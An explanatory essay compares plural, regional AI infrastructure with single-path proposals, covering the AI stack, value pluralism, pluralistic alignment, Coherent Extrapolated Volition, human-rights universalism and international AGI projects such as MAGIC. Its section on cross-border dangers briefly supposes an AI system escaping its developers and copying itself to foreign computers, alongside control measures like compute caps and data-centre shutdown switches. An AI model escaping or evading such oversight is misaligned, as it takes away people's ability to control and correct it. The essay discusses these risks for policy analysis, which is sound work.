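# Plural and Regional AI Infrastructure, or One Path for Everyone

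## What a plural and regional approach to AI means

In a plural and regional approach to artificial intelligence (AI), countries, cultures and political communities build or adapt their own AI systems, and own or govern at least part of the infrastructure those systems run on. Its supporters hold the plural-path view, which is that several directions for AI are legitimate and the world should keep more than one of them open. People who hold the single-path view think that AI development has one correct direction for everyone.

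The dispute matters most to places that did not build the systems they use. Thi Ngoc Anh Nguyen points out in *Governing AI in Viet Nam* that AI relies on globally concentrated chips, cloud services, general-purpose models, capital and expertise. A country that buys from a few foreign suppliers also gets the choices those suppliers made, such as which languages to cover well and which subjects the system will refuse to discuss.

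Two essays in the magazine *Noema* state the plural proposal in its current form. Nathan Gardels, in *A Diverse World Of Sovereign AI Zones*, starts from Benjamin Bratton's prediction in *The Stack* that the world's computing would split into "hemispheres", each with its own full set of layers from raw materials to the user's screen. Gardels sees the United States and China as the two obvious hemispheres and expects many more, with borders that need not follow the old territorial ones. He once asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether state censorship would distort Chinese models. Lee answered that every cultural zone will censor something, whether criticism of the Party in China, speech about race and gender in the West, or blasphemy in the Islamic world.

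Most of this is a forecast that AI systems will differ by region, which does not show that the differences are good. Lee's examples are all of censorship, which a supporter of the plural-path view may well dislike. *A Third Path For AI Beyond The US-China Binary*, by Dang Nguyen, comes closer to a recommendation. Writing about Vietnam's attempt to assemble a system from American, Chinese and Japanese parts, Nguyen describes AI sovereignty as "authorship", meaning that a country decides which data, models and rules go into the AI it uses, while data, talent and computing power still cross its borders. On this account, most countries will never build everything themselves and will instead borrow and adapt. Nguyen also acknowledges that many separately governed systems are harder to keep consistent, to connect and to oversee for safety.

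AI sovereignty in this sense is a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate the AI it depends on. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. A country's position on that range can differ from one part of the technology to another.

### The AI stack, from the ground up

A stack is the set of layers that a computing service depends on. From bottom to top, the layers of the AI stack are energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, data, the base model, behaviour rules, applications and governance. Regional AI infrastructure is any of these layers that a country, a group of countries or a cultural community owns, governs or adapts.

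At the energy layer, regions inevitably differ in their power sources and in how large their AI infrastructure can grow. These differences depend more on water supplies and power grids than on values. Cruzes (2026), writing as a network engineer in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, treats electricity, cooling and water as the hard limits. A training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts. Once a rack of chips draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, air cooling alone cannot keep up, so operators turn to liquid cooling, and the lack of a water permit can block plans for more computing power.

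Variation in chips would require regions to design or make their own, or at least buy from several rival makers. Few regions can do either. Vietnam's national champion, for example, runs its AI on processors from the American firm Nvidia. A "sovereign" data centre full of one foreign company's chips gives its owner no independence at this layer. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites research that found Nvidia to be among the earliest and main promoters of the phrase "sovereign AI", which is a reason to treat the label with care.

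A country can host data centres and cloud services without controlling them. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what the machines are doing and to act on it. A health ministry could keep every patient record in the country and still depend on a foreign contractor to restart the servers.

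Language and culture enter AI models through data. A region could train models on its own archives, court records, local press and recordings of minority speech. It could also fund its own tokenizer, the tool that cuts text into the units a model processes. Dang Nguyen mentions Indonesian funding for tokenizers built around the country's languages.

The base model is the large general model that others adapt for particular uses. Regions can train one from scratch, as the United Arab Emirates did with its Falcon series. Continuing to train an existing open-weight model on local material is cheaper. Anyone can download, run and adapt such a model's trained parameters, but its licence sets out who may modify the model and whether they may sell the result.

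Behaviour rules determine what a model will say and do, and they are probably the cheapest layer to change. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels compares two texts. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China ruled that generated content should embody "core socialist values", while an early OpenAI mission statement called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills". The comparison is a little unfair, since the first text binds every provider in a country and the second expresses a company's hopes, but both show how strongly behaviour rules can reflect political values.

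At the application layer, variation means different products and defaults. Dang Nguyen suggests that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, might favour efficiency over negotiation if it comes from an American stack, while one from a Vietnamese or Indonesian stack might allow for informal hierarchies and group consensus. This is conjecture, but differences in governance already exist in law. The European Union sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each tier, while Vietnam requires advance approval and domestic handling of data.

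The upper layers are easier to vary than the lower ones, but writers disagree about how much this matters. Cruzes argues that control over models and data is useless if a region cannot build, power and cool the machines. Dang Nguyen thinks a country that relies on foreign chips can still shape how AI is used through rules about where data goes and on what terms anyone may deploy a system. Cruzes's own analysis brings the two views closer. Training is very hard to move because it ties thousands of chips into one synchronised machine, but inference, the everyday running of a finished model, moves more easily. A region that could never train a leading model might therefore still run and adapt one, as long as others keep releasing the weights and selling the chips.

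### One ethics, one technical route, one controller

"AI has one correct path" can mean three things. It can mean that one set of values is right for everybody and that every AI system should follow it. It can mean that one way of building advanced AI beats the others, and that everyone will end up using it or fall behind. Or it can mean that one company, government or international body should own or command the most capable systems.

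A person can accept any of these and reject the rest. A human-rights lawyer may believe that torture is wrong everywhere and, partly for that reason, want no single government to control AI. In his remark about censorship, Lee assumes one technical route and many ethics, because every zone builds large language models and then restricts them by its own standards. Someone who fears that advanced AI could escape human control might want a single world authority over it and have no opinion on whether liberty outranks family duty. An engineer might want several rival designs in case the favourite fails, and still think that harm means the same thing everywhere.

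Whether AI has one best technical route and who controls AI are separate questions, but in practice the first can affect the second. If the best route needs enormous computing power, few organisations can follow it, and control tends to concentrate among them. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review disputes that inference, citing existing open-source projects as evidence that AI development does not require a monopoly, and that small and large models, public and private ownership, and central and federated infrastructure can coexist. It acknowledges that unequal access to data hosting and large-scale computing limits the open projects' influence. Whether one route leads to concentrated control therefore depends on the cost of following it, which can change.

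### Monism, value pluralism and relativism

The claim about ethics needs the most care, because opponents of "one ethics" often get taken for people who think that anything goes.

Philosophers call the one-answer view monism. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known critic, broke it into three assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarises: every genuine question has exactly one true answer; a dependable path leads to that answer, even if nobody has found it yet; and all the true answers fit together without contradiction. In the narrower sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), a monist thinks there is only one ultimate value, such as happiness, and that friendship, liberty and the rest matter only because they contribute to it. This narrower monism dominated the history of philosophy, but Blum counts only a few contemporary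 authors who defend it.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real goods, that they can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. Mercy can conflict with justice, and liberty with public order. Berlin thought such conflicts can arise even when nobody has misunderstood anything, and that whatever one chooses, something of real worth is lost.

Relativism, unlike pluralism, holds that moral claims are right or wrong only relative to a culture or standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* separates this thesis about truth from two others also called relativism, the observation that people disagree deeply about morals and the advice that they should tolerate one another. Berlin's example of a relativist was someone who takes coffee white, meets someone who takes it black, and sees nothing further to discuss. The problem with this attitude is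 obvious when the disagreement is about human sacrifice.

Pluralism does not entail relativism, because how many values there are is a separate question from whether they hold for everyone. Suppose honesty and kindness are both good for every human being, and no formula ranks one above the other. Pluralism is then true, but relativism is false, because a society that saw no value in honesty would be mistaken, whatever its traditions. Relativism does not entail pluralism either, since a culture's own standard might recognise only one supreme good.

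Some critics think that Berlin's version still collapses into relativism. Their strongest evidence is his description of values as "incommensurable". If two goods share no measure, a choice between them looks like mere preference, like a taste for coffee. Defenders usually read him more moderately, as saying that no master formula exists but that people can still compare goods sensibly in a particular case, as they do all the time. Berlin also held that humanity shares a core of values, which is why people can agree across cultures that slavery is wrong. The reply works, but it doesn't explain how people reason case by case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Berlin never gave a systematic account of such reasoning.

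Value pluralists can defend regional AI and still object when a region's rules make its chatbot defend slavery, whereas relativists have no ground for objecting. Pluralists can also accept that two decent societies will weigh privacy against public safety differently. But pluralism alone does not establish that regions should do the weighing. As Berlin acknowledged, values also clash within cultures, so pluralism could be used to support a different AI for every town or every person. And someone who rejects value pluralism may still want regional AI for another reason, such as distrust of concentrated power.

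### Many views in one model, or many models

Arthur Mensch, the founder of the French AI company Mistral, told the *New York Times* that AI models shape "our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. Gardels quotes him in support of plural AI. The argument assumes that a model owned in one country will express only that country's values, but a single model might be able to express many sets of values if its owner allowed it.

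*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for one model to be pluralistic.

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, let *W(x)* be the set of reasonable answers, meaning those that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind them or that large parts of the population would agree with. An Overton-pluralistic model returns all of *W(x)* and nothing outside it. The weakness of this definition is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include too many, the model will give baseless views as much space as serious ones.

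A steerable model takes a question and an attribute, such as a moral tradition or a political outlook, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. Somebody has to decide which attributes are available, and broad ones like "Asian values" invite stereotypes.

A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30 per cent of that population would give a certain answer, the model gives it 30 per cent of the time. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but the model also reproduces harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and nobody can say which population a worldwide product ought to match.

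These goals can conflict. An opinion that 5 per cent of people hold might appear in every answer from an Overton-pluralistic model but in one answer out of twenty from a distributional one.

Sorensen and colleagues also ran a small test of models' default behavior. They gave multiple-choice opinion questions to several models before and after "alignment", the further training that makes a raw model follow instructions and suit human raters, and compared the spread of answers with that of survey respondents. Their measure of distance is zero when two spreads are identical. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 before alignment to 0.51 after it, and every model tested moved in the same direction on the opinion questions. The distance between the Japanese and American publics was 0.26, so each model was further from both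 publics than the publics were from each other. The test covered one question format and old, mostly small models. It shows that ordinary training can narrow a model's answers, but not whether developers who aimed for breadth could achieve it.

All three definitions describe diversity within a single model. Diversity among models requires several systems that differ from one another and are separately controlled. Either can exist without the other, since one global model might present every side of every question while ten regional models might each present only a single official view. In practice, the owner of a single steerable model decides which viewpoints users anywhere in the world may select. With several separately owned models, each owner can restrict viewpoints as much as it likes in its own region.

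### An example: the care home

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old woman lives alone and has fallen twice this year. Her son asks an AI system whether he should move her into a care home. Her safety, her independence, his duty to her, and his job and marriage are all at stake. All of these matter, but he cannot fully protect them all.

Suppose everyone uses one AI model, with one set of behaviour rules written by people who prize individual choice. The son gets advice to find out what his mother wants, a list of questions to ask when visiting care homes, and reassurance that he need not feel guilty. The advice is decent, but it treats the matter as one between two individuals, and it mentions that she might move in with him only near the end, as a burden. A family in Hanoi gets the same answer as a family in Ohio. Someone who defends a single ethics for everyone will say this is right,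 because a mother's wishes count equally in both places. A value pluralist can agree that her wishes count in both places but deny that they must always come first.

The company could make that one model Overton-pluralistic. The son would then read the reasons people give for choosing a care home, paying for help in her own flat, or having her move in with him. Someone at the company would have to decide whether to include the view that a daughter, if there is one, ought to give up her job, since large parts of some populations would agree with it. A distributional model would serve him worse, because it would in effect pick his advice at random from public opinion.

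With a steerable model, the son can ask for advice from a Confucian, Catholic or secular liberal outlook. A Confucian answer may begin with what a son owes his parents and treat the care home as a last resort. This gives him more than the single answer did, but it has two problems. First, if the system guesses a user's outlook from language or location, a Vietnamese speaker with good reasons to choose a care home may get a lecture on filial duty. Gardels warns that his own contrast between Western individualism and Asian interdependence is a simplification. Second, the son controls the steering without his mother, so he can keep changing the outlook until the advice suits him.

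Now suppose there are several regional models. One comes from a country where adult children have a legal duty to support their parents and care homes are scarce, and its answer begins by suggesting that the brothers and sisters meet. Another comes from a country with public care and strong rules on consent, and its answer begins with the mother's own decision. Each draws on local law, prices and waiting lists, and the son can complain to a regulator who speaks his language. But a government short of money might write behaviour rules that make its model praise care at home in order to spend less on care homes, and justify this as local culture. A son whose views differ from his neighbours' might also find that his regional model accommodates his views less than the global one does.

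Much of the difference between these answers is factual. One global model with good local information could report the law on family support, the price of a home and the length of the waiting list as well as a regional model could. The single-path and plural-path views disagree about how much weight an answer should give a son's duty relative to his mother's independence when he has not said which matters more to him, and about who sets that default.

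## The case for a single path

Someone who believes in a single ethics will want the same default for the mother and son whether they live in Hanoi or Ohio. Other supporters care less about that default than about the cost of building AI or the danger of losing control of it. The main arguments for a single path rest on moral agreement, universal rights, engineering and global risk. If sound, some would justify a shared ethics, and others a shared technology or only a shared rule.

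### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for one ethics in AI. Yudkowsky proposed that a machine far more capable than any human, acting on everyone's behalf, should serve the wishes people would have if they understood more, as far as those wishes agree. The proposal does not include a list of values.

The argument has two premises. The first is that helping people means doing what they would want if they were better informed and had thought more, which may differ from what they ask for. The second is that people from very different cultures would then want some of the same things. The conclusion is that a machine acting for everyone should pursue those things for everyone.

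Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to take box B, so handing him box A does not help him.

The machine would do something similar for every living person. It would model each person's mind and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting others. Fred also wishes he were free of hatred. Without it, he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Because nobody forms values alone, the model would also include people growing up together, arguing and influencing one another.

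Yudkowsky names three ways these estimates can go wrong. "Spread" means the machine cannot predict what a person would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would resent both getting a banana and not getting one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

Extrapolated wishes "cohere" when those of many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and there is no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine should not fill everyone's life with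 cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Yudkowsky came to regard these rules as provisional before he finished the paper, because a built-in requirement to compromise might be almost impossible to remove later.

Where people's wishes diverge, the machine should leave the matter open. The word "coherent" has misled people into thinking the proposal assumes that everyone's wishes agree. In a remark reproduced on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explains that the machine should act on the parts that agree, and that he does not assume all of them do. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea in an online reference work, gives an example. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the machine should keep people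 from being turned into paperclips and stay out of the choice of toppings. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

The proposal might not produce a single answer in the care-home case. Well-informed families everywhere might want the mother to be safe and have a say, but still disagree about how much her son owes her.

Yudkowsky includes all of humanity because he thinks programmers have no special right to decide its future, and because he wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the machine. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers considering what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building it. They would like him to obey the Qur'an, but they know he won't. The best advice he might take is to consult what he and everyone else would want if they were wiser, and by the same reasoning the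 al-Qaeda programmers should do so too. People who disagree about what is right might therefore agree on a procedure, as long as nobody has seen the result.

However, somebody still has to design that procedure, and the details matter. The version on Arbital gives equal weight to everyone now alive. A commenter on the page points out that others could argue for including the dead or future generations, or for weighting people by their present influence, and that none of these choices is obviously neutral. Critics also say the approach takes rational convergence for granted. This is not quite fair, because the proposal includes instructions for handling disagreement, though it would achieve little if people agreed on almost nothing.

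If the proposal worked, it would establish a shared ethics that extended only as far as the agreement it found. It would not show that the world should have only one powerful machine, because it assumes one from the start. Even Arbital describes the design as too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, so it is not a guide to writing a chatbot's behaviour rules today.

### Moral truths that any good reasoner could find

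Yudkowsky doubted that there was one grand moral theory to discover. Some moral realists are more hopeful. Hassan defines moral realism in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* as the view that there are objective moral facts. Realists who expect convergence also hold that reasoning can discover these facts, as it does in mathematics, and that better reasoners will discover more of them. Good enough reasoners should therefore arrive at the same morality wherever they started. An AI system that reasoned about ethics better than any human could then advise everyone.

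A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit gives the argument some of its appeal. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will hurt. His preferences are consistent and rest on no factual mistake, yet they seem irrational. Parfit used the case to argue that a preference can be irrational in itself. People who expect convergence also claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognize that such preferences are irrational and that other people's pain matters as much as its own. This further claim is harder to defend, because a mind could be superb at achieving its goals without ever questioning them.

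According to Hassan, many philosophers hold that moral realism is false if there are "fundamental" moral disagreements, meaning ones that would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts. On this view, if realism is true, such people would eventually agree. A realist can reject this view, because there could be moral facts that some people would never reach from where they began, however carefully they reasoned.

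There is some evidence that moral views converge. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Views about slavery, civil rights and the status of women have improved in much of the world over the past few centuries. AI might also remove many of the factual and logical mistakes that cause people to disagree.

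Forethought still doubts that these trends will lead to full agreement. People who disagree about the purpose of life can all value health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose, but they may stop agreeing once everyone has plenty of both. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. The spread of liberal values might also owe more to which countries industrialised first and won the big wars than to better reasoning.

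A defender of convergence might reply that these doubts rest on too high a standard. Forethought asks whether people will agree on everything that a nearly ideal future requires. Even if all of its objections are right, people could still agree on much less, for example that slavery is wrong.

If the realist argument is sound, it establishes a shared ethics, possibly a very detailed one, but it gives little support for shared technology. If every good enough reasoner finds the same moral truths, then systems built separately in Hanoi, Paris and Nairobi will find them too, and nobody needs to merge the systems. A realist can also be a value pluralist and think that, as a matter of moral fact, families may reasonably settle the care-home question in more than one way. The argument also gives no authority to a company's current behaviour rules, unless somebody can show that its model reasons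 about ethics better than the people it advises.

### Wrongs that are wrong everywhere

Another argument starts from the premise that some acts, such as torture and slavery, are wrong everywhere, whatever the local law or custom. The second premise is that an AI system should not endorse a grave wrong or help anyone commit one. Together, these imply that no system should endorse torture or slavery for any user in any country. This argument does not depend on predicting what wiser people would think.

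Local law does not excuse a manufacturer who knowingly sells shackles to slave traders, and it is hard to see why it would excuse an AI company. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the first premise but resists the second because they think a tool should follow the law of the place where it runs.

Human-rights universalism is the most developed view of this kind. It holds that people have certain rights simply because they are human, so no government or culture can take those rights away. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. The Declaration prohibits slavery and torture without exception. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty of 1966, lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency, but not the bans on slavery and torture.

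The United Nations had only 58 members in 1948, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Universalists therefore also point to the 1993 Vienna conference, where 171 states reaffirmed by consensus that human rights are universal. Governments sign such texts for many reasons, and some signatories have continued to torture people. Universalists hold that these governments are violating a right that does not depend on their good behaviour.

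Suppose an interrogator asks a regional AI model how long he must keep a prisoner awake before the prisoner will sign anything. The region's behaviour rules require the model to assist the security services. On the universalist view, the model should refuse, and the people who wrote the rules were wrong to require this. The model could still explain how nineteenth-century planters defended slavery, because describing a defence is different from endorsing it.

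Yudkowsky's proposal does not guarantee this refusal. In a published exchange, a questioner worried that an extrapolated majority might take away a minority's rights, and Yudkowsky agreed that his design did not rule this out. He declined to include a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. As a safeguard, he offered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. His modesty is reasonable for a long list of rights, but people can be unsure about some rights and still be sure that slavery is wrong.

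The universalist argument establishes a shared ethical minimum, which any number of separately owned systems could respect. Above that minimum, human-rights law allows countries to differ. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's conviction of a publisher over a frank schoolbook that circulated freely in most of the other member states. The judges reasoned that Europe had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge. A universalist could likewise accept national differences in many of an AI system's defaults, while refusing to accept them on torture.

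### The same methods and a shared bill

The engineering argument is about efficiency, and its first premise is that the same methods work in every country. Developers in Abu Dhabi and California train a language model the same way: they have it predict text, measure its errors and adjust its parameters to reduce them. Developers in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates have all built language models on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017.

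The second premise is that much of the cost comes before anyone uses the model. The cost per user is *F/n + c*, where *F* is the cost of training the model, *n* is the number of users and *c* is the cost of serving each user. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A model with a billion users needs one dollar from each of them to cover that cost, while a model with ten million users needs a hundred dollars from each, which puts small countries at a disadvantage. Ten regions that each train an equivalent model also spend ten times *F* in total, when they could have shared one model for *F*. The conclusion is that the world should train a few models, or even one, and share them.

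An industry is a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. AI moves closer to this as training becomes more expensive. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

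People who want to pool these costs often cite CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House notes that CERN's member states combined money and expertise to do research on a scale that none could have managed alone. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations applies the idea to Europe, and judges that competing in large general-purpose models takes more investment than any single European government or company can afford. But this argument supports a regional project as much as a global one. If Europe as a whole can afford to train such a model, the cost of training gives it no reason to share one with the rest of the world.

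At most, then, the engineering argument supports sharing technology, mainly at the layers with large upfront costs, such as chips and base models. Behaviour rules cost little to vary, so a dozen countries could share one base model and each give it different rules. The model wouldn't need a single owner either, if whoever trained it released the weights. Models trained with the same method will also learn different things if they are trained on different texts. Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that a region needs the most expensive kind of model, which has to be checked against evidence about what cheaper models can do.

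### Dangers that cross borders

According to the control argument, at least one rule must bind the whole world, because some AI accidents and attacks would cross borders. A system that escaped its developers' control could copy itself to computers abroad, and a pathogen designed with AI help could spread anywhere. A rule covering only some countries would leave everyone exposed to accidents and attacks that began in the others.

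Suppose ten developers in ten countries each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If nine of the countries ban the work, their citizens still face the tenth country's 1 per cent risk, although they had no say in it. Each country also has a reason not to stop alone, because it would lose the benefits of its own AI and still face the risks from everyone else's.

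*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a rule of this kind. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The draft treaty would impose a worldwide moratorium on AI development that its drafters consider dangerous. They argue that the race towards more powerful systems will probably continue unless regulation halts it.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes how such a cap might work. Developers would have to report training runs above a lower threshold and submit to audits by their national authorities. Runs above a higher threshold would be illegal by default. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track their customers' computing use. Governments would later also monitor the supply of advanced chips. Hausenloy and colleagues chose compute because it is physical, easy to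 detect and necessary for every kind of AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Google's PaLM model had already exceeded that in 2022, so the cap would have stopped developers from training another model of that size. The researchers acknowledge that compute may become a poor guide to danger as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. They propose lowering the limit over time, but this would gradually bring more ordinary computing under international control.

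Of the four arguments, this one requires the least uniformity. It justifies one shared rule, and a country that obeys the rule can still own its data centres, train its own smaller models and write its own behaviour rules. A supporter of plural paths can accept all of this and still disagree about whether many systems under such a rule are safer than one.

### Proposals for a single international project

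Some writers want one international institution to build the most advanced AI for everybody. One slogan for this idea is "CERN for AI". Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, points out that the term can refer to very different designs with very different outcomes, and he isn't sure it is worth keeping.

MAGIC is the strictest of these designs. It would be the only organisation in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and would work in a highly secure facility isolated from the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a system after training is too late, because its abilities might improve rapidly during training. They argue that governments should regulate such systems before anyone builds them, as they do with biological weapons. They also argue that competition favours unsafe systems, because safer designs are slower to develop and less capable, and that an institution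 with no rivals could stop whenever it failed to prove a design safe.

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that adopts the MAGIC plan, adds a democratic argument. A few private companies now make decisions that could endanger everyone, and a public international body would let the world oversee those decisions. Hausenloy and colleagues make a similar point about poorer countries, which have little power over foreign technology companies on their own. Membership in MAGIC would give them some influence and a share in discoveries such as new medicines, since passing scientific knowledge to one more country costs almost nothing.

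MAGIC would not restrict narrow AI, so regions could still build their own translation or medical tools. But for the most powerful systems, MAGIC goes well beyond what the control argument establishes. A worldwide ban on dangerous training runs would be one shared rule. Exempting one institution from that ban requires two further premises, that somebody should build advanced AI and that one builder would do it more safely than several. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They do not address whether governments would agree to MAGIC.

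Forethought's 2026 proposal focuses more on politics. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation governments set up in 1964 to run a shared communications satellite system. Nine countries would found "Intelsat for AGI": the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would pay one or more companies to develop AGI and would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop such training would receive a share of the equity and cheap, restricted access to the models.

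Forethought gives two main reasons. A monopoly would give the developers time to slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months. And a coalition would make it harder for any one country to use superintelligence to rule the others. To protect against the United States seizing the project, leaders from all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought only tentatively favours the plan, and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

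The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, which determines votes, and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including which basic values the developers give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to choose those values without any other country's support. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give countries other than the United States a say.

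## The case that ethics will not converge

Forethought's plan would have governments vote on the basic values of the most advanced AI. Other researchers doubt that there is one set of values for such a vote to find. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that people will go on disagreeing about ethics, and that AI developers should design for the disagreement instead of trying to end it. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, but they present the argument as their own opinion, not the company's.

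### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

Leibo and colleagues want AI safety to drop the assumption that rational agents would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. They find this assumption in much of the writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and especially among the "rationalists" who gather on the website LessWrong. Their main example is Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

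If the axiom is true, a lasting moral disagreement is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this "mistake theory". Leibo and colleagues prefer a version of what he calls "conflict theory", in which people disagree because their interests, histories and ways of life differ.

They call the assumption an axiom because they think one can drop it and keep the rest of AI safety, much as mathematicians can drop one of Euclid's axioms and still have a geometry. Euclid's parallel axiom, in its usual modern form, is that for any straight line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. Mathematicians spent about two thousand years trying to prove this from Euclid's other axioms. In the nineteenth century they found that no proof was possible, because there are consistent geometries in which the axiom is false. If many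 such lines pass through the point, the result is hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. If none do, and a few other axioms change to fit, the result is elliptic geometry, which resembles the geometry of a globe. A triangle on a globe with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles.

The comparison with geometry shows only that the axiom of convergence can be dropped without contradiction, which is no reason to drop it. Flat geometry is consistent too, but a ship's navigator can't choose it for that reason, because the Earth is round. Ideal reasoners likewise either would or would not agree, whatever anyone assumes. Leibo and colleagues partly accept this, since they also describe convergence as something to study empirically. Their case therefore depends on evidence that disagreements last, and on the claim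 that planning for them is more useful than hoping they will end.

Leibo and colleagues give examples of deep disagreements. Christians believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. Some societies think a fair division gives everyone the same, while others would give more to those who need more, worked harder or have higher rank. Each idea of fairness leads to a different economy and different ways of settling disputes. Leibo and colleagues think some of these disagreements remain even when people have more education, information, time to think and freedom from domination.

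They extend the argument to facts. Every community has what they call epistemic norms, rules about what counts as good evidence, such as experiments, scripture or the word of elders. In a longer paper on the same theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) discuss research in which different groups largely agreed that chatbots should put factuality first. They suspect that the agreement was shallow, because the groups would have disagreed about what the facts are, for example about who won the 2020 American presidential election.

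This is the least convincing part of their case. Joe Biden won that election, and people who deny it are mistaken, whatever their community's norms. The 2024 paper also describes two communities that predict events by different methods, one by training its members to notice their own biases and the other by having them bet money. Their norms differ, but their predictions can be checked against the same events. An argument for moral diversity doesn't need to claim that facts depend on a community's norms, and it is more persuasive without that claim.

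### Rorty, Berlin, Walzer and Mouffe

The quilt in the 2025 paper's title comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a huge quilt of many colours, rather than getting "a clearer vision of something true and deep". For Leibo and colleagues, the patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches are the courts, laws, customs and habits of compromise that let those communities share a society. They compare today's alignment researchers to astronomers searching the sky for a hidden order of values, and would like more of them to work like tailors, with the cloth they have.

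Rorty used small examples, such as the differences between Christians and Muslims in one Bosnian village. He hoped to join such groups by pointing out many minor things they had in common, without appealing to a shared human essence. He therefore expected some differences to shrink as sympathy grew. Leibo and colleagues put more weight on institutions that work even when sympathy does not grow.

Isaiah Berlin gives a reason why people might still disagree about morality after correcting every mistake. He read Machiavelli as showing that a ruler cannot combine Christian humility and mercy with the boldness and severity that made the Roman republic strong. Someone who fully understands both ideals still has to choose between them, and learning more facts will not settle the choice. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 lecture, Berlin argued that monism is dangerous as well as false, because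 people who believe in one final solution can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. Leibo and colleagues have a milder form of this worry, that a search for the one true set of values will become coercive because the searchers will dismiss any view that does not fit.

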